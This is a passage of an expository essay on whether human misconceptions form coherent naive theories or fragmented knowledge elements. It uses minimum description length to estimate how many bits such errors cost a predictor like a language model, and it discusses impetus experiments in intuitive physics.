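# Coherent naive theories or fragmented knowledge: how compactly human misconceptions can be encoded

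## The two views of naive knowledge

Naive knowledge is what people come to believe about moving objects, living things, the earth or other minds without formal teaching. Much of it works well enough in daily life, but some of it is wrong. A misconception is a wrong naive belief that many people share and that leads them to predictable wrong answers. Since about 1980, psychologists and education researchers have collected misconceptions in physics, biology, astronomy, programming and statistical reasoning, and found that teaching corrects many of them only slowly. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, wrote that the average student does not complete this process until well into the second decade of life.

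Researchers agree that people hold naive ideas but disagree about how those ideas are organised. On the theory view, naive knowledge of a domain is a small set of connected principles that a person applies consistently. On the pieces view, it is a large stock of small, loosely connected elements, and different situations trigger different elements.

### One wrong answer, two accounts

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and a researcher asks what forces act on it after it leaves the hand. A physicist who ignores air resistance will name only gravity, which slows the ball, stops it for an instant and brings it down. Many people instead say that the hand gave the ball a force that carries it upward and gradually runs out, and that gravity takes over at the top.

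In *Naive Theories of Motion*, McCloskey (1983) took answers like this as evidence that people acquire well-developed theories of motion from experience, and that these theories resemble pre-Newtonian physics. On his account, people believe that setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that then fades. They deduce the wrong answer about the ball from this false general principle, applying it as a physicist would apply Newton's laws.

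The education researcher Andrea diSessa explains the same answer without the premise. People have a sense that more effort brings more result, that competing influences end with the stronger overcoming the weaker, and that opposed influences sometimes balance. None of these ideas is specific to balls or even to physics. According to diSessa (2018), in *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"*, a question about the top of the toss, where the ball changes direction, makes people think of one influence overcoming another. They then need an upward influence for gravity to overcome, so they use the force from the hand. On this account, a person puts the "theory" together on the spot, and might not have done so if the question had been slightly different.

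One answer to one question cannot separate these accounts, since both were built to yield it.

### The theory view and its moderate form

Carey's version of the theory view compares a child's learning to a scientific revolution. According to *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* (Özdemir and Clark, 2007), she distinguishes concepts from the beliefs that connect them, such as "people are animals". A child can change such a belief fairly easily, but changing the concepts themselves is slow and hard because the child's intuitive theory determines them. Carey calls the concepts of children and adults incommensurable, meaning that neither set translates cleanly into the other.

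In *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012), Gopnik and Wellman characterized theories by their structure, function and dynamics. A theory's structure represents causes coherently and abstractly, often using things nobody can observe. People can use the theory to predict, interpret evidence and work out what would happen under some new action. The theory also changes in response to evidence, sometimes in its highest principles. The fading force in the ball fits the structural part well, since it is an unobservable cause that explains why thrown things slow down.

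Gopnik and Wellman also conceded that earlier versions of the view had been vague about how children learn theories. Their remedy is Bayesian. A child has several hypotheses at once and gives each a probability, which evidence then shifts according to the rule

P(H | E) ∝ P(E | H) × P(H),

where P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to test the theory view. A child in the middle of such a change may answer from one hypothesis now and from another a minute later, so some inconsistency is what Gopnik and Wellman would expect.

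Not all supporters of the theory view think that everything a child knows takes the form of a theory. Gopnik holds that even newborns may have theories. Carey and Spelke disagree in *Science and Core Knowledge*, crediting infants with several core systems of knowledge that are like theories only in some respects.

The developmental psychologist Stella Vosniadou defends a more moderate position. She uses "framework theory" to mean a few deep assumptions that constrain the specific models a child builds, such as that unsupported objects fall, or that motion needs an explanation while rest does not. (Gopnik and Wellman use the same phrase for the abstract upper level of their theories.) A child who assumes that motion needs an explanation will look for something that keeps the ball going, and a force from the hand is an obvious candidate. Vosniadou (2019), in *The Development of Students' Understanding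 of Science*, grants that framework theories lack the consistency and explanatory power of scientific ones and that people are not aware of holding them. She presents her position as a third option, but on the point in dispute she sides with the theory view, because she expects each child to have one of a small number of models and to use it consistently.

### The pieces view

On the pieces view, an element is one small unit of naive knowledge. diSessa's elements are p-prims, short for phenomenological primitives. These are expectations that people abstract from common experience and for which they neither have nor want a further reason. He thinks people have hundreds or thousands of them. Minstrell calls his elements facets and bases them on what students say and do in physics classes. His examples include that the bigger object exerts the greater force, that objects weigh nothing in space,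 and that more batteries make a bulb brighter. Several of his facets are true in some contexts. diSessa calls it a category error to sort p-prims into true and false, since each one works in the situations where people normally use it and fails elsewhere. For the same reason, he considers the word "misconception" misleading.

The review essay *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow* illustrates the mechanism with an example. Lamps look brighter and fires feel hotter from nearby, so people learn that closer means stronger. When asked why summers are hot, they answer that the earth is closer to the sun then. The question triggered a good rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, and they may never have held a false theory of the seasons.

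Both views are easy to caricature. Özdemir and Clark point out that theory theorists do not think children test hypotheses as scientists do, and that the pieces view does not reduce thought to independent bits colliding at random. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, allow that some elements take priority over others and that some apply very widely.

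Vosniadou objects that the supposed primitives of the pieces view depend on a framework. One such p-prim is that more effort brings more effect and more resistance brings less. She argues that to form it, a child must already distinguish animate things from inanimate ones and know that effort usually comes from animate things when they push or pull. She adds that a loose stock of elements does not explain well why some theory-like errors are so hard to correct through teaching. The first argument has some force against the idea that elements arise in complete isolation. But it shows at most that elements depend on a few very general distinctions, and a person could draw all those distinctions and still give unrelated answers to questions about force.

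### One person, many questions

The two views predict different patterns of answers when the same person answers many questions. The essay on misconceptions gives the example of the belief that need drives evolution, such as that cheetahs became fast because they needed to catch prey. If this belief belongs to a theory, a student should apply it wherever need could conceivably be a cause, and should also hold related beliefs, such as that offspring inherit traits that arose from need. If it comes from a general element, "need is a reason for change", only some questions about evolution will trigger it, and the student may hold any view of inheritance.

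There is evidence of both patterns. In a study by Michael Ranney that diSessa and colleagues describe, people predicted the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. These are the same physics problem, but only 20% of the participants gave matching predictions. Even when people called the two situations "fundamentally similar", only 31% of the paths they drew agreed. In contrast, Ioannides and Vosniadou could assign almost 90% of 105 Greek schoolchildren to a single meaning of "force" across 27 questions, though diSessa and his colleagues failed to reproduce this result. Anderson and colleagues varied the mass and speed of objects across tasks and found that people's predictions shifted with the context, while their explanations were fairly consistent. Researchers may therefore find more evidence of coherent theories when they collect explanations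 than when they collect predictions.

Schooling complicates the test further. Vosniadou expects children to hold consistent models before they encounter the scientific account and hybrids of the two afterwards. Some children try to make their hybrids consistent, but others don't, as when a child says that night comes because the sun goes behind the mountains and also because the earth moves. Vosniadou complains that both rival camps drew their evidence from secondary-school students, university students and adults. If she is right, fragmented answers from people who have taken physics lessons are weak evidence about the knowledge they started with.

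Two students whom diSessa interviewed show that a single answer can be a poor guide to how a student thinks. J began with a perfect textbook account of the tossed ball, with gravity as the only force. When the interviewer asked what happens at the top, she began to change her account, first adding air resistance that grows stronger, then an upward force from the hand that equals gravity "for a second" before gravity overcomes it. Over the following sessions the interviewer pointed out the contradictions and then taught her the physics with a computer. She gave a flawless one-force explanation, but when he asked her to leave out an incidental remark about energy, she went back to two forces. She said afterwards that she felt both explanations were the same. K started with two forces, but she noticed the problem when the interviewer redirected her attention. She changed her mind, gave her reasons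 and never returned to the old account.

A test that scored only first answers would have classified J as a physicist and K as someone with a naive theory. J is diSessa's best evidence, because it is hard to see how someone with a theory could gain and lose it depending on which part of the toss she is looking at. K supports his view less, because she replaced one general account with another, all at once and for reasons, which is close to what a theory theorist would have predicted. The two cases show that both kinds of student exist, but two are too few to show which kind is more common.

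### What "coherent" means

diSessa and his colleagues concluded that part of the trouble lay in the words. Neither "coherent" nor "fragmented" had a clear definition, so they proposed to replace the single question with more exact ones, under three headings.

Contextuality is the range of situations an idea covers. A physicist's theory is meant to cover a wide range. Someone with thirty ways of thinking about motion, each for a different range of situations, might never contradict herself, but nobody would say she has a theory of motion. The ranges may also overlap, so that two ideas apply to one situation and lead to different predictions, or their boundaries may shift while the person thinks. diSessa and colleagues call a system with many elements, overlapping ranges and ad hoc boundaries "crowded-irregular", and offer it as the clearest case of fragmentation.

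They acknowledge that nobody has a neutral way to count situations. Some preschool children in their study thought that the colour of a block affected the forces on it, so questions the researchers had intended as identical were different for those children. Conversely, many people see a connection between the balance of a pair of scales and the balance of someone's karma, which a physicist treats as unrelated. They infer that researchers may never be able to say whether intuitive physics is more fragmented than intuitive psychology.

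Relational structure is how ideas connect. A person might deduce one idea from another, or merely find the two similar. One system might contain many ideas that follow from one another almost as theorems do, while another contains a few ideas held together only by loose analogy. Which is more coherent depends on whether coherence is judged by the number of ideas or by how they connect. The researchers' own experiments provided almost no evidence on this question, and they largely left it aside.

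Specification is how much a researcher must say to describe an idea. For the idea of force they list what a full description would include:

- in which situations a person thinks that a force exists;
- roughly how large the person takes it to be;
- what sort of thing it is, for instance whether it sits inside an object or can move from one object to another;
- how several forces combine;
- what a force does, for instance whether it produces speed or a change of speed.

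McCloskey stated the naive theory of motion in two sentences. In this theory, the force is inside the moving object, and the object slows because the force fades. The two sentences don't cover whether a table pushes up on a book (physicists say it does, and most beginners deny it) or what happens when two forces meet. If people answer these questions differently, the two sentences were short only because they omitted that variation.

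This makes the dispute very close to one about how long a description of naive knowledge must be, although neither side has fixed a unit for measuring that length. diSessa and colleagues describe the theory view as the claim that naive knowledge is "compactly characterizable", meaning that "relatively little needs to be said" to describe it. They argue against this claim on the grounds that naive knowledge has too many fairly independent parts for a short description. Minstrell and his colleagues track hundreds of facets in elementary physics, and diSessa posits at least as many p-prims.

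### Prediction as compression

Information theory has such a unit, the bit, and a rule that converts predictions into lengths. Call any system that assigns probabilities to what people will say or write next a predictor. A language model is one, and so is a teacher who can guess which mistakes a class will make. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit people's answers to a receiver as strings of zeros and ones, and that both have the same predictor. They agree on a codeword for each possible answer, and no codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one ends. Short codewords are then a scarce resource. A codeword of one bit uses up half of all possible strings, a codeword of two bits a quarter, and a codeword of L bits a fraction 2^−L. The cheapest arrangement on average gives each answer a share of the strings equal to its probability. An answer with probability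 p therefore costs

−log2 p bits.

An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. A near-certain answer takes almost none. (A single codeword must have a whole-number length, but a sender who encodes a long run of answers together can come within a bit or two of the sum of these values.) A better predictor therefore shortens the message. Training usually adjusts a language model to minimize the number of bits needed to encode a large body of text.

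In an invented example, a hundred people say whether an upward force still acts on the ball while it rises. Seventy say yes, which is wrong, and thirty say no. A predictor that contains only Newton's physics gives "no" a probability of 99%. Each of the seventy wrong answers then takes 6.6 bits to encode, and the whole list takes about 465. A predictor with no information gives each answer 50% and needs only 100 bits. One that gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% needs about 88. Physics alone predicts these answers worse than no information does, because people do not reliably say what is true. A predictor of human text has to encode the error as well as the fact, which it still needs because thirty people in the example and nearly every physics textbook give the correct answer.

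The two views differ measurably in how much a predictor of people's answers must store. If people hold a few theories, the predictor can store each theory once and, after seeing a few of a person's answers, predict most of the others. If people have hundreds of elements, it must store them all, along with whatever it can learn about which situations trigger which elements. A full count would add the bits needed to state the predictor's model to the bits needed to encode people's answers using its predictions. This would also ease the problem of counting situations, but only for a given body of text, where each question counts as many times as people actually answer it.

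The true account of a domain can also be measured by how many bits it takes to encode. Newtonian mechanics is short to state and covers an enormous range of cases. On the theory view, a naive theory of motion can also be short and wide in scope, so a predictor might save very little by encoding the truth instead of the error. On the pieces view, the errors come from many local habits, so the truth could take far fewer bits to encode. How many bits does it take to encode human errors, and does the truth take fewer? The answer may well differ between moving objects, living things and minds.

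## How many bits a body of errors costs a predictor

A full count of the bits includes those the sender needs to transmit the predictor's model, if the receiver does not already have it. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned this total into a method for choosing between models, the minimum description length principle. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains its simplest form, the two-part code. Of all the candidate models, one chooses the model M with the smallest value of

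L(M) + L(D | M).

Here L(M) is the length of the model M, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to encode the data D given the model. If the model assigns probabilities, L(D | M) = −log2 P(D | M).

One of Grünwald's examples is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. A sender could transmit every number, or could transmit the formula for Newton's law, the heights, and the small differences between the measured times and the times the formula predicts. The formula takes a fixed number of bits to state and saves some on every row, so including it shortens the message for a long table but not for a very short one. A formula with as many adjustable numbers as the table has rows could match every measured time exactly, but stating it would take about as many bits as stating the times.

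### One rule, forty elements and random mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to errors. In an invented example, each question on a test has four options, one of them correct. The predictor contains the true theory of the domain, so it can work out which option is correct. Assume for now that it is also told which people's answers are wrong. Specifying which of the three wrong options a person chose then takes log2 3 = 1.585 bits, if all three are equally likely.

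Suppose that everyone who gets a question wrong chooses the same wrong option. The predictor could store a table of these shared wrong answers, at 1.585 bits per question. But if the answers all follow from one false principle, such as a force from the hand that gradually runs out, it could store the principle instead. Suppose the principle takes 200 bits, which is about two short sentences, since good compression reduces English text to very roughly one bit per letter. The table is slightly smaller for 126 questions, at 199.7 bits, but the principle is smaller from 127 questions on. For 1,000 questions, the table takes 1,585 bits, while the principle still takes 200.

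Now suppose that the shared wrong answers come from forty separate elements. Each takes 30 bits for its content, such as "more effort brings more result", and 20 bits for its trigger, a description of the situations in which people use it. The library takes 2,000 bits in total and beats the table only from about 1,262 questions on. Both break-even points come from one formula:

number of questions = extra bits in the model / bits saved per question.

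Each element breaks even at 32 questions. An element that explains only three or four answers on the test takes more bits to encode than it saves, even if people really hold it.

If people who don't know the answer pick a wrong option at random, the predictor has no rule to store, and a table doesn't help because the next person may pick another option. Each such mistake takes 1.585 bits to encode, so the total keeps growing with the number of mistakes. On a test of 10,000 questions, the wrong rule would still take 200 bits and the library 2,000, but one person who picked a wrong option at random every time would add 15,850.

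These lengths describe the pattern in people's answers, which may differ from how people store what they know. For neural networks, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces it. If people had forty separate knowledge elements that happened to produce the same answers as one 200-bit rule, a predictor would need only those 200 bits. Someone else might have a single theory with so many exceptions that it took thousands of bits to state. A short description is therefore evidence that answers are regular, but only indirect evidence that people hold a theory.

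### Who is wrong, and when

The example has so far left out the selector, the information that tells a predictor which answer system, or which element, produces a given answer. In Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, the cost of a text that mixes correct and incorrect solutions has a separate term for it:

L(T1) + L(T2) + L({z_i}) + Σ L(a_i | T_{z_i}).

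T1 is the true theory, T2 is the alternative, a_i is the i-th answer, and z_i indicates which theory that answer came from. The third term is the selector.

Suppose 100 speakers each answer the same 1,000 questions, and half of all the answers are wrong. If each speaker is either always right or always wrong, the selector takes one bit per speaker, or 100 bits. A speaker's first answer shows which theory they use, so the other 999 need no selector. If each speaker switches unpredictably between the two theories, every answer needs its own bit, for a total of 100,000 bits.

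That is the maximum, for speakers who use both theories equally often. When one of two possibilities has probability p, the average cost of saying which one occurred is

H2(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

Encoding the answers of a speaker who uses one theory 90% of the time and departs from it unpredictably takes 0.469 bits per answer. Encoding the answers of a hundred such speakers would still take about 46,900 bits, even though most teachers would probably call them consistent.

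Switching takes far fewer bits to encode when it depends on the question. If all 100 speakers are wrong about the same 500 questions, one list with a bit for each question works for all of them, and the selector needs at most 1,000 bits. If the wording of the questions shows which ones people will get wrong, a 20-bit trigger may be enough. People with fragmented knowledge can therefore be fairly easy to predict, as long as a predictor can learn the triggers.

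diSessa and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always can. They think that the order of the questions, or the way a student happens to approach a problem, may change which element the student uses, and that the reasons for such changes can be complicated enough to make them look random. They also cite an experiment by Brown and Clement, who got students to see "springiness" in situations where they do not usually see it. This took about twenty minutes, and the students went on seeing it afterwards. A predictor that had the students' answers but no record of those twenty minutes would have to treat the change as chance.

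The totals for the 100 speakers are as follows. They leave out the true theory, which every version needs.

| Source of the wrong answers | Bits to specify the wrong answers | Total, each speaker consistent | Total, unpredictable switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong rule | 200 | 300 | 100,200 |
| Forty shared elements, stored as a table of answers | 1,585 | 1,685 | 101,585 |
| Forty shared elements, stored as elements | 2,000 | 2,100 | 102,000 |
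| Random mistakes | 79,248 | 79,348 | 179,248 |

A library of elements takes seven times as many bits to encode as a single rule when speakers are consistent, but the difference is less than 2% of the total when they switch unpredictably. For a predictor, the length of a naive theory may thus matter much less than how reliably people use it, which McCloskey's two sentences about the fading force don't specify.

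Krestnikov points out that when triggers are unpredictable, so that chance decides which of N rules produces each answer, the selector grows in proportion to the number of answers times log N. Choosing at random among all forty elements would take log2 40 = 5.3 bits per answer, more than three times the 1.585 bits needed to specify the wrong option directly. A predictor would do better to drop the library, and the answers would then take as many bits as random mistakes. The library still helps somewhat if only two elements could apply to each question and they lead to different wrong options, because choosing between them takes one bit instead of 1.585.

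*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial text to show why a language model might keep track of how consistent its sources are. Each example makes two claims about different subjects, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first claim to infer which case it is in saves H2(ρ) bits on the second, provided that the number of possible answers is large. The saving is one bit when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

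Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this kind of clustering in news articles in which annotators had marked each event as true or false. Of the events the annotators were certain about, 2.09% were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. The clustering is real but so weak that, on these figures, knowing whether one event is false gives a predictor less than a thousandth of a bit of information about whether another is. Annotations of this type are also poor evidence about whether one writer's mistakes go together, because they record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as false.

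### Errors that many people share

A predictor needs only one copy of a rule or element, however many people share it. Shared among 100 speakers, the wrong rule takes 2 bits per speaker and the library of elements takes 20. If every speaker had a private library of forty elements, storing them all would take 200,000 bits, or 2,000 per speaker.

Storing an element that only one speaker holds would also waste bits. If the 1,000 questions are divided evenly among a speaker's forty elements, each element accounts for 25 answers. Specifying those answers one at a time takes 39.6 bits, while storing the element takes 50. The best predictor would therefore leave the element out and treat the answers as random mistakes, even though the speaker had a reason for each one. If all 100 speakers shared the element, specifying their answers one at a time would take 3,962 bits, so the element would clearly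 be worth storing.

For those 25 questions, a shared table still takes slightly fewer bits than the element. But the table doesn't help with question 1,001, whereas an element, like a rule, also predicts what people will say about situations the predictor has never encountered, provided the trigger is right. In practice, whether a predictor stores an error also depends on how often the text repeats it and on the predictor's capacity.

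On the pieces view, people can still share the same elements. diSessa's p-prims come from common experience, and almost everyone has pushed a heavy object and found that more effort produced a greater result. A predictor of a whole population could therefore need few bits for the elements but many for their triggers, which may depend on each person's history.

### What the truth gains

The compression advantage of truth is the number of bits a predictor saves by encoding the true account of a domain rather than the competing false one. Suppose the true theory takes 200 bits. Its advantage is zero over a wrong theory of 200 bits, and 1,800 bits over forty elements on a long test. On a test of 1,000 questions, the advantage over the forty elements falls to 1,385 bits, because the table encodes the wrong answers in fewer bits than the elements do. Random mistakes leave the predictor no false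 account to encode. The hundred speakers' 50,000 random mistakes take 79,248 bits, and the next 50,000 will take as many again.

The advantage over the elements does not grow in this way. Spread over 100,000 answers, 1,800 bits comes to 0.018 bits per answer, and over ten million answers to 0.00018. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. A model adds a fixed number of bits, which is its own length, plus the bits its inaccuracy wastes per item times the number of items. With little data the model's length matters more, so a simple model is best even if it is inaccurate, but with enough data the most accurate model is best, however complex it is.

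They tested whether neural networks behave like this, using networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. In one version, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more. In another version, each image carried one of a set of small watermarks that predicted the answer very well, but only for a network that had memorised the set. The networks relied on shape at first and moved to the watermarks as the data increased. Across all the versions, the amount of data at which the networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the amount predicted from description lengths, though the networks switched gradually.

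The memorised watermarks resemble a library of elements, since both take many bits to store but save more in the long run. If predictors of human text behave like these image classifiers, the bits needed to store forty elements will delay learning them but not prevent it. This is a large extrapolation from coloured digits, but the formula leads to the same conclusion.

A true explanation can also be longer than a false one. "The earth is closer to the sun in summer" takes fewer words than an explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis. With few examples, a two-part code might be shorter if it uses the error. Grünwald insists that preferring short models is a strategy for learning from small samples, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Whether the truth compresses better in a given domain depends on the domain and on the errors people make in it, so any such advantage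 needs evidence.

### Encoding, preferring and stating the truth

Even if the evidence showed a large advantage, it would not follow that a predictor tells the truth. Encoding the truth, preferring it and stating it are different, though easy to confuse. A model encodes the truth if it contains a description that yields the correct answers. It prefers the truth if it gives correct answers more probability than their frequency in the text justifies. It states the truth if it produces the correct answer when someone asks.

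A predictor should encode the truth whenever people state it often enough. Without a theory, specifying the answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so a 200-bit true theory is shorter than a list of correct answers for more than 100 questions. By the same reasoning, a predictor should encode any wrong theory that people use often enough.

Neither argument gives it a reason to prefer the truth. If people's answers follow the probabilities p* and the predictor uses the probabilities p, the average cost of an answer is

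H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the number of bits that no predictor can avoid, and D(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that result from using the wrong probabilities. D(p* ‖ p) is zero only when p equals p*. This is why, in the ball example, the predictor that needed the fewest bits gave the correct answer a probability of 30%, the share of people who chose it. An ideal predictor, with unlimited data and capacity, reproduces the human mixture of right and wrong answers, however long the theories behind them are.

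Suppose that 70% of people choose the same wrong answer to one of the four-option questions. A predictor that contains the wrong theory gives that option 70% and the correct one 30%. A predictor that leaves the theory out because it is too long, but has learned how many people go wrong, divides the 70% among the three wrong options, at about 23% each. The correct option still has 30%, but it is now the most likely single answer.

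Random mistakes have the same effect even in an ideal predictor. If people spread their errors evenly over three wrong options, the correct answer is the most likely one when more than a quarter of people get it right. If everyone who errs picks the same wrong option, more than half must get it right. So if 30% of people answer correctly, a program that always outputs its most likely answer could be right every time when the errors are scattered and wrong every time when they are shared. A program that draws its answers at random according to their probabilities would be right 30% of the time in both cases.

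Researchers can mistake this splitting for a preference. They often compare the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. Krestnikov shows that a model with no preference passes this test too. If half of the text is correct and the errors take N equally common forms, a model that reproduces the frequencies gives the correct answer 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so the correct answer wins whenever N is at least 2. His alternative is the probability share:

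P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)).

The sum includes every wrong answer that the errors could produce, and a model that only reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 0.5 for any N. By this measure, his largest early models showed a modest preference for the truth over random errors but none over most consistent false rules, and making a false rule longer did not increase the preference for the truth.

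Whether a model states the truth also depends on the selector. Suppose a text opens with several answers from someone who believes in the fading force. A good predictor will continue with more such answers, even if it encodes Newton's laws perfectly and would use them to continue a textbook.

### The choice of description language

All of these comparisons assume that a theory has a definite length. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints some data D. Write this length as K_A(D) for programs in language A and K_B(D) for programs in language B. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c, the same for all data, such that

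|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c.

The proof puts an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for D in language B. The result is a program in A that prints D and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives a version with a single universal machine. The machine's programs begin with e zeros and a one, where e is the number of the language to use, and this prefix adds e + 1 bits.

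Random mistakes take more bits to encode with every answer, so their total eventually exceeds c, which does not grow with the data. The theorem therefore supports conclusions about random mistakes, but it is much less useful for comparing two short theories. Kolmogorov, a founder of this branch of mathematics, remarked in 1965 that reasonable languages should differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which he thought close enough to give a definite complexity to the text of *War and Peace*. But a few hundred bits is as long as the entire wrong rule in the example. A change of language can also shorten one theory and lengthen the other, so the gap between them can shift by as much as 2c.

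Moreover, the theorem doesn't limit c to hundreds of bits. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that c can be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this by adding to an ordinary language one very short command that runs a long program of one's choice. The theorem still holds whether that command encodes Newton's laws or the mistaken idea of a fading force, and whichever one it encodes then takes very few bits to express.

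A tie between two theories of 200 bits therefore means little, and so would an advantage of 50 bits either way. The true theory's 1,800-bit advantage over the forty elements is more reliable, but it also depends on the vocabulary. If a language already had short words for pushing, blocking and balancing, each element might take 15 bits instead of 50, and the advantage would shrink to 400 bits. diSessa and his colleagues found no neutral way to count situations, and they similarly propose as a starting assumption that physics and intuition each look fragmented from the standpoint of the other. A description language built from the terms of physics would make naive ideas look scattered, and one built from everyday terms might do the same to physics.

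Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness with a refined version of the method, which measures how many different patterns of data a family of models can fit. He illustrates it with Stevens's and Fechner's laws, which both relate a physical quantity such as light intensity to its perceived strength. Each has two adjustable numbers, but when researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens's fitted them better in 67% of cases. Stevens's law is more flexible, so the refined method penalizes it more, whatever notation it is written in. A library of elements with adjustable triggers would presumably be very flexible too. The refined method helps to compare families of models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but it does not fix the length of one particular theory, such as Newton's or McCloskey's, and someone still has to decide which families to compare.

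Another response is to let the predictor supply the language. L(M) is hard to state for a neural network because it depends on how precisely the network's millions of weights are written. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead use a prequential code, which encodes each batch of answers with a network trained only on the earlier batches. The receiver can train an identical network along the way, so the sender never transmits the weights. The regret is the total code length minus what the fully trained network would have needed for the same answers, and it stands in for the length of the model. By this measure, a pattern is simple if the network learns it quickly. Suppose the learner in the invented example gives the three wrong options equal probability for the first fifty shared wrong answers, then predicts all later ones perfectly. It would need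 about 79 bits to learn the wrong rule, rather than 200, because its starting assumptions supply the rest.

This makes the length measurable, but the result depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a learning algorithm can contain prior knowledge that shortens some descriptions, and they suggest that earlier training does the same. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats even an untrained network's architecture as a prior that assigns short codes to some hypotheses and long codes to others. A language model's training data is in effect part of the description language. A model trained on many physics textbooks might learn to predict Newton's answers to a new set of questions after a few examples, while one trained only on children's conversations might learn the fading force sooner.

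## Moving objects: impetus theory, small elements or correct physics with noisy perception

According to diSessa and colleagues, mechanics may be the most researched topic in the study of naive ideas. The two views have competed over it since 1983, when one book contained both McCloskey's chapter on naive theories of motion and diSessa's work on the pieces view, as diSessa recalls in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm* (2017). According to a third account, which gained ground in 2013, people reason with roughly correct physics and go wrong because they perceive positions and speeds imprecisely. If so, a predictor could use the true theory to predict people's errors as well as their correct answers.

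### Tubes, aeroplanes and pendulums

In their best-known experiment, McCloskey and his colleagues showed students diagrams of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The correct answer is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways once it is out. *Naive physics*, a 1980 newspaper article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that 15 of the 47 students had never studied physics, 22 had taken a high-school course and 10 had taken at least one college course. For a C-shaped tube, 33% drew a path that kept curving. For a coiled tube, 51% did, according to Cooke and Breedin (1994) in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*.

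McCloskey also asked about a ball dropped from a moving aeroplane, and 36% of people predicted that it would fall straight down. The ball keeps the plane's forward speed while it falls, so without air resistance its path is a parabola. A ball swinging on a string also follows a parabola if someone cuts the string at the lowest point of the swing, when the ball is moving horizontally. If they cut it at the end of a swing, the ball is briefly at rest and falls straight down. McCloskey studied this problem too, and Cooke and Breedin later gave three versions of it to people with and without a college physics course. Among those who had to draw the path, people with a course were right 62% of the time and people without one 24% of the time. Some participants found it unclear when the string broke, so the question itself may have caused part of the difficulty.

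People make similar mistakes with real objects. In one experiment, a quarter of the participants pushed a puck through a curved tube in a way that suggested they expected it to keep curving. In another, children who saw a ball drop from a moving toy train seemed to believe that it would fall straight down.

McCloskey also interviewed 13 people for about two hours each and concluded that 11 of them believed in the fading internal force, which he called "impetus". His impetus theory has two principles: setting an object in motion gives it impetus, and the impetus then fades, either by itself or because of outside influences. These principles cover the tossed ball but do not alone explain the answers about tubes and aeroplanes. The curved path out of the tube requires the further assumption that impetus can be curved. The straight fall from the aeroplane requires the assumption that an object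 acquires no impetus when something else carries it, since otherwise the ball would move forward. Ranney (1994), in *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, points out how different these two errors are. People expect the ball from the tube to keep its earlier motion but the falling ball to lose it. He concludes that there are several impetus theories, which differ over what the force is, how it fades and whether another force can overcome it.

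The difference between 33% for the C-shaped tube and 51% for the coil is also ambiguous. People who believe in impetus might think that a ball picks up more curved impetus when it spends longer going round. But people with no theory, who simply continue the most striking shape in the picture, would also draw more curves after a coil.

Age gives a better clue to where the idea comes from. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-aged children were more likely to draw a curve. If the error came from clumsy perception, the youngest children should have done worst. The results suggest that children acquire something in the early school years that leads them to the wrong answer, but the study doesn't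 show whether it is a theory or a habit.

### The tossed coin without an impetus theory

diSessa's p-prims can produce the impetus answer although none of them mentions impetus. Four of them are enough for a coin that someone tosses straight up:

- *Force as mover*: a push makes a thing go in the direction of the push. Shoves, kicks and throws trigger it.
- *Dying away*: an effect fades once whatever started it has stopped. Things that someone sets going and then leaves alone trigger it, such as a struck bell or a rolling ball.
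- *Dynamic balance*: two opposed influences of equal strength cancel out. A standstill triggers it when a person can see two sides to a conflict.
- *Overcoming*: the stronger of two opposed influences gets its way. A reversal triggers it, as when one side in a tug of war starts to slide.

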